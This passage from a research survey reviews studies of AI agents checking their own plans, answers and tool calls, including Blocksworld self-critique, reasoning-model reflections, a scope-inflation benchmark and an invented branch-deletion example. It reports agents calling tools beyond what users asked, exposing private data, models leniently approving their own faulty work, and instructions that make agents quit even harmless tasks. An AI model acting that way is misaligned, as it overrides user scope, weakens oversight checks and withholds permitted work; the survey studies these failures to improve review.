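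(The Blocksworld counts in the paper don't agree with each other. The summary has 64 false approvals among 345 invalid plans, while the breakdown by type of plan adds up to 49.)

### Deliberate errors and the model's own errors

The Blocksworld breakdown also shows that a developer who tests a model only on constructed errors can underestimate how often it approves its own invalid plans. GPT-4 approved 11% of the invalid plans that the researchers had made (32 of 300) but 38% of its own (17 of 45), more than three times the rate.

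Most of this difference comes from the kinds of plan in the two groups rather than from GPT-4 preferring its own plans. A third of the constructed plans were random sequences of moves, and GPT-4 rejected all of them. Another third consisted of legal moves that didn't reach the goal, and it rejected 98 of 100. The rest contained a move that was impossible at that point in the plan, such as picking up a block with another on top. GPT-4 approved 30% of these and 37.5% (15 of 40) of its own plans with the same fault, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance.

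GPT-4 was bad at spotting impossible moves, whoever had made the plan, and impossible moves were also the mistake it usually made. This is a measurable example of the shared-error problem, in which a model tends to make the kinds of mistakes it is bad at catching.

### Which part of the review fails

In a loop like this, a reviewing model may give a verdict, explain what is wrong, and use the explanation to write a better version. Stechly and colleagues tested these steps separately.

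GPT-4's verdicts on its own solutions did the most harm in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, where it rejected nearly every correct solution. Replacing its verdicts with those of a checking program raised the success rate in graph colouring from 2% to 38%, even when the program didn't explain its rejections.

GPT-4's explanations were worse than its verdicts. Of its own Blocksworld plans, 40 contained an impossible move. It correctly rejected 25 of these, but never correctly identified the first impossible move and its unmet conditions. In graph colouring, it often claimed that two points of the same colour were connected when they weren't. An agent that revises its plan to fix a nonexistent fault may leave the real one in place.

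To see whether GPT-4 could use a good explanation, the researchers had the checking programs supply one. In three of the four puzzles, it made little difference whether the program said only that the solution was wrong or also pointed out an error. The researchers conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters. But their Blocksworld results don't fit that conclusion well:

| Feedback from the checking program (Blocksworld) | Puzzles solved |
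|---|---|
| None, up to 15 fresh attempts with the same prompt | 68% |
| "Wrong", with no reason | 60% |
| The first error | 87% |
| All errors | 83% |

Here GPT-4 did make use of a correct explanation. It just couldn't write one.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before its verdict helped on some puzzles. In Game of 24, the false approval rate fell from 10.4% to 0.2%, the false rejection rate fell from 20.7% to 4.3%, and the share of puzzles the loop solved rose from 3% to 32%. In Blocksworld, the false approval rate fell from 18.6% to 7.6%, but the false rejection rate rose from 15.5% to 23.9%, and the share of puzzles solved fell from 55% to 53%.

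These figures shouldn't be used as estimates for a current agent, because GPT-4 is obsolete and later work has improved self-review of plans with more detailed critique prompts. They show how much a false approval rate can depend on the puzzle, the prompt and the point in the loop where it is measured.

### Answers that reasoning models reconsider

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "let me double-check", and continue for several more paragraphs. They do this review unprompted and give no formal verdict, but we can see whether the answer changes.

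*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) analysed this behaviour in eight reasoning models, ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to DeepSeek-R1-0528. Each model produced 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics collections. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then marked every line that contained a possible final answer. Human checkers reviewed 426 of these marked answers and agreed with about 94% of them.

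The researchers call the text between one such answer and the next a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if a correct answer stays correct or the model repeats the same wrong answer, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes correct. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective.

Most of the answers that the models confirmed were correct, and a good reviewer should leave correct answers alone, so the figure of over 90% is not a false approval rate. The counting method also makes corrections look rarer than they are, because a model may state the same answer many times.

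In a hypothetical example, a model solves ten problems and states an answer five times for each, which makes four reflections per problem and 40 in total. Nine of its first answers are right, and it repeats them throughout. The tenth is wrong, but the model corrects it in the first reflection and then repeats the correct answer. Although the model caught its only mistake, just one of its 40 reflections (2.5%) is corrective, and the other 97.5% are confirmatory.

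Something like this affects the real figures, because most of the models restated their answers more often on easy problems. Magistral Small, for example, stated an answer 9.3 times per solution on MATH500, the easiest of the five collections, but 3.9 times on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition.

The accuracy of first and final answers is more informative. The table shows three of the eight models, with each collection given equal weight.

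| Model | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Wrong final answers as a share of wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 93% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is the final error rate divided by the initial one. Qwen3-8B started with 18.8% of its answers wrong and ended with 15.3% wrong, and 15.3/18.8 is 81%. It therefore left at most 81% of its wrong first answers uncorrected. The true share is lower if the model also turned some right answers into wrong ones, because the 15.3% includes those new errors. Across all eight models, this upper limit runs from 81% to 93%.

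We can't tell how far below the limit the true share is. Models sometimes lost correct answers, since final accuracy was lower than first accuracy for a few combinations of model and collection. For instance, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 53.3% to 52.1%.

A separate training experiment by Kang and colleagues comes closer to measuring how often models approve a wrong answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on a reasoning model's solutions and found that a correct answer followed a wrong one 3.6% to 5.9% of the time. The rate was about the same whether none or all of the training solutions contained a correction, so training on successful corrections didn't make the models correct themselves more often. The other 94% to 96% of cases aren't all approvals, because in some the model moved to a different wrong answer.

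These later checks have some value. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points and reduced token use by 30%. That might be a reasonable trade for an arithmetic problem, but before an irreversible command, the added accuracy could easily be worth the extra tokens.

### Checks after an answer has been given

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, studied the same habit in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, another open reasoning model. Both models often checked their work after reaching a first answer. While checking, DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, but in all five it changed only the format and left the mathematics the same. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three correct ones to wrong.

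The researchers labelled each reasoning step and found that most of the checking just went over previous work again. The models rarely examined why an attempt had failed or changed their method as a result. That would explain why the checks found so little, since a model that repeats its steps will probably make the same mistake again.

In a follow-up, the researchers took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the reasoning off after that answer and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change its approach. The model then reached the correct answer in 43 cases (69%). So in many of these cases the model could solve the problem but had not done so when it first checked its answer.

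But this doesn't show that the prompt improved the model's judgement. As in Tsui's test of the word "Wait", every initial answer was wrong, so reconsidering could only help. The paper also has no comparison in which the model simply tried again without the prompt, which might have corrected some of the 43 anyway.

Newer models may also check their work better. When the researchers repeated the analysis with MiniMax-M2, a later reasoning model, solutions with more self-checking were more likely to be correct, which wasn't true of the earlier models. Most of the checking was still the simple kind. This correlation could mean that checking helps, or that the model has more time to check when it has already found the answer.

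### Self-checks in working agents

*Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that tries to improve an agent's harness automatically. A language model reads the logs of failed runs, works out where the trouble began and proposes a change, such as a new check. The program then tests the changed harness and keeps the change only if the results meet criteria set in advance. The paper lists the self-checks that the program kept and those that it dropped, which is a useful record because researchers seldom publish the checks that did nothing.

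One check could intervene once per session, when a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to finish its work. It relied on the agent's own log of what it had done. In development it intervened once, which made no difference to the results. Without an independent count of the sessions that should have been stopped, we can't tell whether the check approved work automatically or had little to catch. It also ran at the end, so it couldn't have prevented a destructive command earlier in the session.

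Two other checks came earlier. In one, the agent wrote and graded its own tests before changing the code. This cost 1.3 times as much as ordinary Claude Code and produced identical results. The other required the agent to keep a log before writing its first file, which brought no gain.

Vestrum did keep one check that runs before an edit. When the task is to repair existing code, the harness blocks the first change until the agent has written down a property the code must preserve and a script to test it. But the agent's repair instructions already led it to write both beforehand. A check like this can approve nearly every edit because earlier instructions have dealt with the problem, and in that case a high approval rate is a good sign.

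Other checks were too strict. In UltraHorizon, an agent has to work out the hidden rules of an environment and then commit to an answer. One check made an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 wait until it had collected enough different observations. The check held back the answer in every episode, and the agent scored 26.7, compared with 36.7 without the check.

An auditor for final answers also intervened often. It used GPT-4o mini to compare each answer about an agent's past actions with the original records, and it rewrote 82 of 120 answers (68%). Of the rewritten answers, 5 went from wrong to right and 9 from right to wrong or only partly right. About 30% of the answers had been fully correct to begin with, so the auditor repaired roughly 6% of the flawed answers and spoiled about a quarter of the correct ones. Its instructions probably contributed to this, because they gave the records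 priority over the draft. A more cautious version changed 12 of 44 answers, repairing 6 and spoiling 4.

The check that replaced these auditors ran earlier, when the agent saved a note to its memory. It compared each note with the source and repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined in development. Saving a note is a write operation, so this check is closer to reviewing a tool call than an audit of a finished answer is. Its approval rate was the lowest in this group except for the check that held back everything, but the count doesn't show that all 17 notes needed repair.

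Parashar and colleagues conclude that self-checks work better when they compare an intermediate result with recorded evidence than when they reconsider a finished answer. Their results are consistent with this, but the numbers are small, and Vestrum ran only one search in each setting. Vestrum also selected for higher benchmark scores, so a check that stops one disastrous deletion in ten thousand commands would almost certainly have looked useless and been dropped.

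### What a rate for tool calls would require

The entries in the Vestrum record mostly show whether a check improved the results. They don't give the verdicts on an agent's first proposed calls, sorted by whether the calls were sound. Khullar and colleagues found a fivefold rise in false approval of unsafe patches, but that doesn't give us a rate. Approval rates for separate reviewers, such as those in coding products, don't measure self-review, because those reviewers didn't propose the calls.

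To measure self-review of tool calls, a developer would have to record whether the agent approved each first proposal, whether it sent the call back for revision, and whether the call was sound by an independent standard. As in Blocksworld, the developer would need to keep first proposals separate from later ones. Suppose an agent approves 80 of its first 100 calls, revises the other 20 and approves all the new versions. A log of the calls that ran would show 100% approval, although the agent had objected to a fifth of its first proposals.

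The developer would also need many bad calls, or a set of realistic ones that the agent produced itself. If an agent approved 3 of only 30 bad calls, its measured false approval rate would be 10%, but the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 27%.

### Rates for plans, answers and checks in agents

The table compares the rates for self-review. "Left unchanged" means the reviewer approved the proposal or kept the answer, and a dash means the rate can't be calculated from the available counts.

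| Task | Model and source | Unit counted | Left unchanged | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, last plan in a review loop | GPT-4, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023 | 100 plans | 92% | 84% |
| Blocksworld, one verdict per plan | GPT-4, Stechly and colleagues, 2024 | 100 plans by GPT-4 | 70% | 38% |
| Mystery Blocksworld, one verdict per plan | GPT-4, Stechly and colleagues, 2024 | 100 plans by GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
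| Mathematics, reasoning after the first answer | Eight reasoning models, Kang and colleagues, 2025 | Reflections; first answers for the last column | Over 90% | At most 81% to 93%, depending on the model |
| Questions about an agent's past actions, audit of every answer | GPT-4o mini, Parashar and colleagues, 2026 | 120 answers | 32% | – |
| Same questions, check when saving a note | GPT-4o mini, Parashar and colleagues, 2026 | 18 notes | 6% | – |
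| First proposed tool calls | – | Calls before any revision | – | – |

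## How review instructions and available evidence change approval

A developer can ask a reviewing model for only a verdict, or also tell it which checks to make first. A prompt that leads to more rejections may only have made the reviewer stricter, so it also matters how often the reviewer approves good proposals.

### Checking every move in a plan

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write plans for puzzles such as Blocksworld and then review them. The loop was like the one in the earlier GPT-4 experiments and allowed up to ten rounds of revision.

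The review prompt included the rules of the puzzle, with the preconditions of each move. These are the facts that must hold before the move is possible, for example that the hand is empty. The prompt told the model to do three things for every move, in order:

1. Copy the move and its preconditions from the rules.
2. Check whether the preconditions hold.
3. Apply the move and write down the resulting state.

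Only then could it conclude that the plan was correct, that it was wrong, or that it didn't reach the goal.

One of the paper's examples shows what the third instruction adds. Block 1 was on block 4 at the start and had to be there at the end. The model wrote a plan that reached the goal after six moves, but the seventh move was to pick up block 1 from the table. The reviewer had recorded every block's position, so it detected that block 1 wasn't on the table and rejected the plan.

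The table shows the share of puzzles that Gemini solved. In the last column, the checking program VAL reviewed the plans instead of Gemini.

| Puzzle | First plan | After self-review | After review by VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
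| Logistics, harder set | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-grid (a robot moving between rooms) | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-grid, harder set | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

On several of these puzzles, self-review performed almost as well as the checking program. Most of the remaining failures on the harder logistics set and Mystery Blocksworld occurred on puzzles that Gemini couldn't solve in the allotted rounds even with a perfect reviewer.

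The researchers then removed parts of the review prompt and tested each version on 1,000 Blocksworld puzzles. The prompt in each row also lacks everything removed in the rows above it.

| Review prompt | First plan correct | Final plan correct | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Without the rules of the puzzle | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also without the three numbered steps | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4,100 |
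| Also without "verify each action" | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3,400 |

The last version still told the model to verify the plan by reasoning step by step, but the loop then gained almost nothing. A general instruction to think carefully therefore helped much less than telling the model what to check.

Removing the rules lowered the score by only about five points. Gemini had probably seen Blocksworld many times in training, so the drop would probably be larger with an unfamiliar tool. Because the removals were cumulative, the experiment doesn't show how much the numbered steps would matter if the rules were kept.

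The number of calls gives a rough idea of how strict the reviewer was. Each round takes one call to write a plan and another to review it, so the full prompt led to about three plans per puzzle and the barest prompt to about 1.7. The full prompt made Gemini reject more plans, but if it had rejected them at random, the final plans would have been correct about as often as the first ones, roughly 56% of the time. The rise to 79.5% means that the reviews carried information about the plans, either in the verdicts or in the criticism that guided the next attempt. Bohnet and colleagues also found that false rejections were very rare and false approvals were the most common error, so the reviewer was still too lenient even with detailed instructions.

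Asking for several independent reviews helped further. With eight worked examples in the review prompt, 79.7% of final plans were correct with a single review and 84.6% with a majority vote of five. Two reviews did about as well (84.5%). A tie counted as a rejection, so both reviews had to approve the plan. This stricter standard suits a puzzle where wrongly rejecting a plan only leads to another attempt.

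### Why this worked when earlier self-review didn't

In earlier work, GPT-4's self-review helped on Blocksworld but did harm on three other puzzles. The new study differed in its model, its prompts and the language of the puzzles. To partly separate the effects of these differences, Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the older prompts, both in ordinary English and in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. For comparison, the last row shows their own prompts, which included 16 example plans for the planner and eight example reviews for the reviewer.

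| Prompts given to Gemini 1.5 Pro (Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks) | First plan | After self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Older prompts, English | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| Older prompts, English, reasoning before the verdict | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| Older prompts, PDDL | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| Older prompts, PDDL, reasoning before the verdict | 39.2% | 65.0% |
| New prompts, PDDL | 49.8% | 85.5% |

The newer model can't be the whole explanation, because its self-review achieved almost nothing with the older English prompts. Formal notation and reasoning before the verdict each helped, and together they added about 26 points to the first-plan score. PDDL lists every precondition explicitly, which probably makes them easier to check one by one. The new prompts added about 36 points, though some of that may come from the example plans, which could also make Gemini better at revising.

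The benefit of the new method also depends on the model's ability. GPT-4o improved from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld.

The tasks also suited this kind of review because every puzzle came with complete rules and the prompt gave the starting state, so the reviewer had all the facts it needed. By contrast, the documentation for a tool that deletes branches might list its parameters, but it won't include the precondition that no colleague still needs the branch. The study didn't include Game of 24 or graph colouring, so we don't know whether similar instructions would help with those tasks.

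### Tying each call to the user's words

A tool call can be valid and still go beyond what the user asked for. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, measured this with 720 requests in areas such as banking, healthcare and smart homes. Each area had six tools that read private data. For each request, the researchers defined the smallest set of tools that would satisfy the user's literal words, and compared it with the tools that the agent called:

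SIR = (tools called) / (tools required),

where SIR stands for scope inflation ratio. If a user asks for an account balance and the agent also fetches the transactions and the savings balance, SIR is 3. They also recorded the share of required tools that the agent called, which they call the task completion rate (TCR). It doesn't show whether the agent gave a good answer. Subtracting one from the other gives the number of unneeded calls per required tool:

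SIR − TCR = (unneeded tools called) / (tools required).

Their remedy, SelfAudit, is a prompt that tells the agent to list the calls it plans to make and why each is necessary, identify the words in the request that justify each call, and remove any call that it can't justify this way. The agent then makes the remaining calls. It does all of this in one response, so it judges its calls in the same turn that it proposes them, a setting in which Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias.

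The researchers tested the parts of the prompt separately on the less specific requests, using four models that tended to call too many tools (two Qwen models, DeepSeek-v4-Pro and Kimi-K2.7-Code). The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Prompt | SIR | Required tools called (TCR) | Unneeded calls per required tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 2.28 | 0.94 | 1.34 |
| Justify each call | 2.42 | 0.96 | 1.46 |
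| Remove unneeded calls | 1.74 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Justify, then remove (SelfAudit) | 1.68 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

SelfAudit reduced SIR by 26%. Unneeded calls fell by 41% and required calls by only about 5%, so the agents got better at telling the two apart rather than just becoming more reluctant to use tools. The number of categories of personal data that unneeded calls accessed fell by 43%, slightly more than the number of unneeded calls, so the dropped calls tended to expose more private information than the average unneeded call.

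Asking only for justifications made the problem slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues think the models treated a stated reason as permission to make the call. Most of the improvement came from the instruction to remove calls, and even a single sentence telling the agent to call only strictly required tools reduced SIR by 24%.

Longer justifications didn't help, as their length had almost no correlation with SIR (−0.03, p = 0.72). In another test, agents gave generic reasons for their calls and then made every call. SIR fell only from 2.77 to 2.69, which could be due to chance. The researchers take this as evidence that linking reasons to the user's words matters. But that version also lacked a removal step, which the table suggests is the more likely explanation.

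SelfAudit seems to depend partly on words shared between requests and tool descriptions. In a pilot with 50 requests, it reduced SIR by 28% with the original descriptions, but by only 18% after the researchers paraphrased them to remove words shared with typical requests. With so few requests, some of that difference may be noise. Replacing the tools' names with meaningless codes had almost no effect, so the models apparently relied on the descriptions.

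Vague requests are a problem for this method because their wording can justify almost any call. When a user asked, "What's the latest on my social media?", Kimi planned five calls and removed only one. It kept the call for account settings because "my social media" could include them, and the call for the follower list because new followers would be the "latest" ones.

The standard for an unneeded call is also deliberately strict. For "Give me an update on my finances", the benchmark allows only the checking account balance. When people judged a sample of 340 unneeded calls, they didn't want 71% of them, were neutral about 17% and would have wanted 12%, so some of the calls SelfAudit removes would have been welcome.

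### Simpler instructions

Zhang and colleagues also tried five shorter instructions with seven models and all 720 requests. The agents received them before choosing any tools, so they aren't strictly review prompts, but their results are a baseline that a review stage has to improve on.

| Instruction | SIR | Required tools called (TCR) | Unneeded calls per required tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
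| State what the user is asking for, then act | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Do only what the user explicitly requested | 1.42 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Access the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Use only the tools on this list | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The list worked almost perfectly because it contained exactly the required tools, which a developer normally doesn't know in advance. When the researchers added extra tools to it, the agents used them too. Restating the request made no difference, so the agents probably hadn't misunderstood it. The instruction to ask questions appears to hurt performance because no user was there to answer, and the benchmark counted a question as a failure to call the required tools.

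The most relevant comparison for SelfAudit is the instruction to access the minimum data. For the four models in the SelfAudit test, the instruction cut unneeded calls by about 65% and required calls by about 10%, while SelfAudit cut them by 41% and 5%. The comparison is rough because SelfAudit's figures leave out the most specific requests. Still, the instruction seems to have made the agents more cautious overall, and which method is better depends on whether a missing call or an unnecessary one does more harm.

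### An explicit option to quit

Sometimes every available action is risky, and the best choice is to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave agents this option in ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools. ToolEmu has 144 tasks with harmless but incomplete instructions, such as a request to give someone access to a house without enough detail to identify the right person.

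The researchers compared a standard prompt with two alternatives. The first added that the agent could quit at any time. The second said it must quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences, needed more information about the task or situation, or didn't know enough to judge the risk. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

Across 12 models, the mere option to quit raised safety by 0.17 points on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.007. The explicit conditions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The averages hide large differences between models:

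| Model | Safety, standard prompt | Safety, must quit if unsure | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | +0.06 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 points in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The open-weight models, most of which rarely quit, gained about 0.15 points in safety and became slightly more helpful, so averaging over all the models makes the loss in helpfulness look smaller.

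The instruction may also have changed how agents behaved when they didn't quit. GPT-5 quit only 17 of the 144 tasks. For those tasks alone to explain its gain of 0.33 points, its safety score on them would have had to rise by about 2.8 on average, out of a possible 3. It seems more likely that GPT-5 also became more careful on the tasks it continued.

These results don't show whether the agents became better at recognising danger, because Bonagiri and colleagues used only tasks that were risky or underspecified. An agent that quit every task might also have received a good safety score. Helpfulness was already low under the standard prompt, at around 1 out of 3 for most models, so quitting could not reduce it much. It could fall much further on ordinary work, where an agent that takes the instruction literally would have to quit whenever it can't rule out a bad result. A fair test would pair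 each risky task with a safe version and count how often the agent quits the safe one.

### When a confidence score helps

The instructions so far tell a reviewer what to look for in the material it already has, but a developer can also give it new evidence. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) uses scores from a second, smaller model, Qwen3-32B, which reads the conversation, the tool's description and the proposed call. One score reflects the probability the smaller model assigns to the values in the call, such as a date or an account number. Another is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the call is correct.

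To test whether such scores improve self-review, the researchers let an agent finish a sequence of calls and then asked it to revise them. In the first version, the agent saw only its calls. In the second, it also saw the scores for each call. In the third, a placebo, it saw the same scores attached to the wrong calls.

The placebo has as many low scores as the real version, so it gives the agent just as much reason to change something. If the real scores work better, strictness alone can't explain the difference, so the agent must have used the scores to find out which calls were wrong.

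| Test | How the agent can check a call | Result, unaided review | Result, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM, agent A1 | Only against the tool's description | 0.066 | 0.148 |
| xLAM, agent A2 | Only against the tool's description | 0.097 | 0.138 |
| NESTFUL | By recalculating | 0.844 | 0.853 |
| BFCL-v4 | By rereading the tool's real output | 0.892 | 0.892 |

(A1 and A2 are two sizes of a commercial model that the paper doesn't name.)

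On xLAM, a set of single tool calls, the real scores beat the placebo for both agents. They also clearly beat unaided review for A1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for A2. On NESTFUL and BFCL-v4, the scores beat neither unaided review nor the placebo, and Zhao and colleagues found the same for database queries. They conclude that scores help when the agent can't verify a call itself, and that unaided review is enough when it can. The database results also suggest that an agent may be unable to use either kind of review well.

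Agents verified the BFCL-v4 calls by rereading real tool output, which they could do because the calls had already run. An agent deciding whether to delete a branch can't look at the result of the deletion first, so pre-action review is more like the xLAM case, where unaided review did badly.

The scores can also help identify which calls to review when review is limited. When the researchers put one wrong call into each xLAM sequence and allowed the agent to review only one call, reviewing the call with the lowest confidence repaired the error 92% of the time, compared with 42% for a call chosen at random. On NESTFUL, the figures were 65% and 40%.

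### When a random number works as well

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues attached a confidence score to each tool result while agent A2 was working, and let it decide what to do next. They gave one comparison group random numbers instead, and told another about the audit without showing it a score.

| Added to each tool result | Tasks completed, NL2BASH | Tasks completed, AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
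| Nothing | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| Notice of an audit, no score | 38.9% | – |
| Random number | 44.0% | 72.7% |
| Confidence score | 51.8% | 73.1% |

In NL2BASH, which consists of shell commands, the real score did better than a random number. In AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, any number worked equally well. The researchers attribute this difference to how errors appear in the two environments. In AppWorld, failing code usually produces an error message, which already alerts the agent to the failure. In a set of published NL2BASH runs, half of the wrong steps produced normal-looking output with no error text. The scores were also less informative in AppWorld, predicting success no better than chance.

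Without the comparison to random numbers, the AppWorld result would have looked like strong support for confidence scores. Many studies of self-review compare a new prompt only with no prompt, so some of their gains could come from any interruption that makes the model look again. The audit notice didn't have that effect on NL2BASH, but the researchers didn't try it in AppWorld.

Neither experiment tested confidence scores on a call that was waiting for approval. Before a call runs, neither environment gives an error message that could reveal a mistake, so a confidence score seems more useful at this point. However, a score from a model that reads the same conversation can't add a fact that the conversation lacks.

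### Letting the reviewer inspect the system

A reviewer that can inspect the system directly could find such facts. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) includes a critic of this kind among four ways to correct an agent mid-task. The agent's own model acts as the critic in a copy of the environment. In AppWorld, the critic is instructed to check the work so far against the live state of the apps before judging it, and to read without changing anything. If it finds a fault, it sends the agent a critique and a better next step.

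The experiment doesn't isolate the value of inspection, because the other three methods (reflection, advice based on past failures, and an action written by a stronger model) differ from the critic in many ways besides access to the apps. A direct test would compare the same critic with and without that access. The critic also intervenes after an action has run, when some damage may already be irreversible.

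A reviewer with good evidence can still do harm if it intervenes in work that is going well. Li and colleagues took runs in which the agent had succeeded and corrected it at a random step. The average score fell with each of the four methods, by as much as 14 points for Gemma-4-31B and 32 points for Qwen3.6-35B. Some of this drop may come from restarting the run, since an agent can take a different path the second time even without a correction.

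### Illustration: one deletion under two review prompts

The following example is invented, and no experiment here tested this exact check. A developer has told a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent proposes this call:

`git push origin --delete export-fix login-retry`

If the review prompt is just "Is this correct?", a model could reasonably say yes, because the command is valid, both branches exist, and both names match the pattern the agent was looking for. The question doesn't define "correct", so the model can answer it by checking the syntax.

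Now suppose the prompt instructs the reviewer to block the call unless it can cite evidence on each of three points. Tool results and the user's own words count as evidence, but the agent's explanations don't.

| What the reviewer must establish | What the record contains | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Target: what will the call change, and what state is it in? | Both branches are on the shared server, and a colleague committed to `login-retry` yesterday | `login-retry` is in use |
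| Authorisation: which of the user's words cover this change? | "Clean up old branches", with no mention of the server | Not established |
| Reversibility: how could someone undo it? | No result shows that another copy of the commits exists | Not established |

The reviewer blocks the call and asks the developer whether the request includes branches on the server.

We also need a call that deserves approval to test whether the longer prompt helps the reviewer tell good calls from bad ones. Suppose the agent proposes `git branch -d old-header`, which deletes a branch on the developer's own machine. The record shows that the branch is six months old and that its commits are already in the main branch, so deleting it won't lose them. The user's words also cover the deletion, so the same three questions now lead to approval. If the prompt had told the reviewer to block any call whose negative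 consequences it couldn't rule out, the reviewer might have blocked this one too.

The check can still fail. The word "old" is vague enough that a lenient reviewer could interpret it as covering both branches on the server, much as Kimi interpreted "latest" too broadly. A reviewer that can't see the branch listing has no evidence about the target, so it will either block every deletion or guess. Even with the listing, a reviewer may misread it as the agent did.

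## Reviewing in a fresh context or with a different model

A developer can change which model reviews a call and what that model has read, instead of rewriting the review prompt. Developers often remove the conversation that produced the work, hide the user's original request, and replace the reviewing model at the same time. If the reviews then improve, it's hard to tell which change helped.

### What each change could remove

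Removing the conversation could weaken a model's commitment to its earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model answered a question, received advice and answered again. It changed its answer 17.2% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 33.2% of the time when it couldn't. These rates measure how firmly models hold on to an answer, but they don't show whether changing it was an improvement.

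The conversation also contains the agent's reasons for its action, which may persuade a reviewer. According to *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), plausible explanations lead models that judge answers about images to accept wrong ones. Telling the judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question first raised it by 13%. A fresh context removes the agent's reasons only if the harness doesn't copy them into the new prompt. A fresh context also takes the action out of the assistant's turn, where models tend to rate it more leniently.

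A reviewer that sees the user's request may only check the work against it and miss faults that the request doesn't mention. Hiding the request could prevent this, but for a tool call it would also remove the main evidence of what the user wanted.

A different model could catch errors that the original model would still miss in a fresh context. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six open-weight models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model wrote them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was as a judge and how easy its errors were to accept, the researchers found that all six were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. At an odds ratio of 2.3, a model that accepts half of other models' comparable errors accepts about 70%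 of its own. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases.

### Precision, recall and F1

Some studies of fresh-context review ask for a list of faults instead of a verdict, and compare the list with errors that the researcher planted. They use these measures:

precision = (findings that match a planted error) / (all findings),

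recall = (planted errors found) / (all planted errors),

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a document contains five planted errors. A reviewer lists four faults, and two match planted errors. Precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%. If the reviewer lists six more faults and none match, recall stays at 40%, but precision falls to 20% and F1 to 27%.

The share of errors the reviewer misses (1 − recall) resembles a false approval rate. None of the earlier measures corresponds to precision, because precision also depends on how many errors there were to find.

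### The Cross-Context Review experiment

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, March 2026) tested whether a model reviews its own work better in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and planted five errors in each, 150 in total. One error, for example, made a function count Saturdays as working days.

The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 sessions. A program matched the model's findings to the planted errors by location, wording and type. The table gives the corrected results, which exclude one run of the single same-session review.

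| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session with the request | The request and the artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session, artifact only | The artifact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

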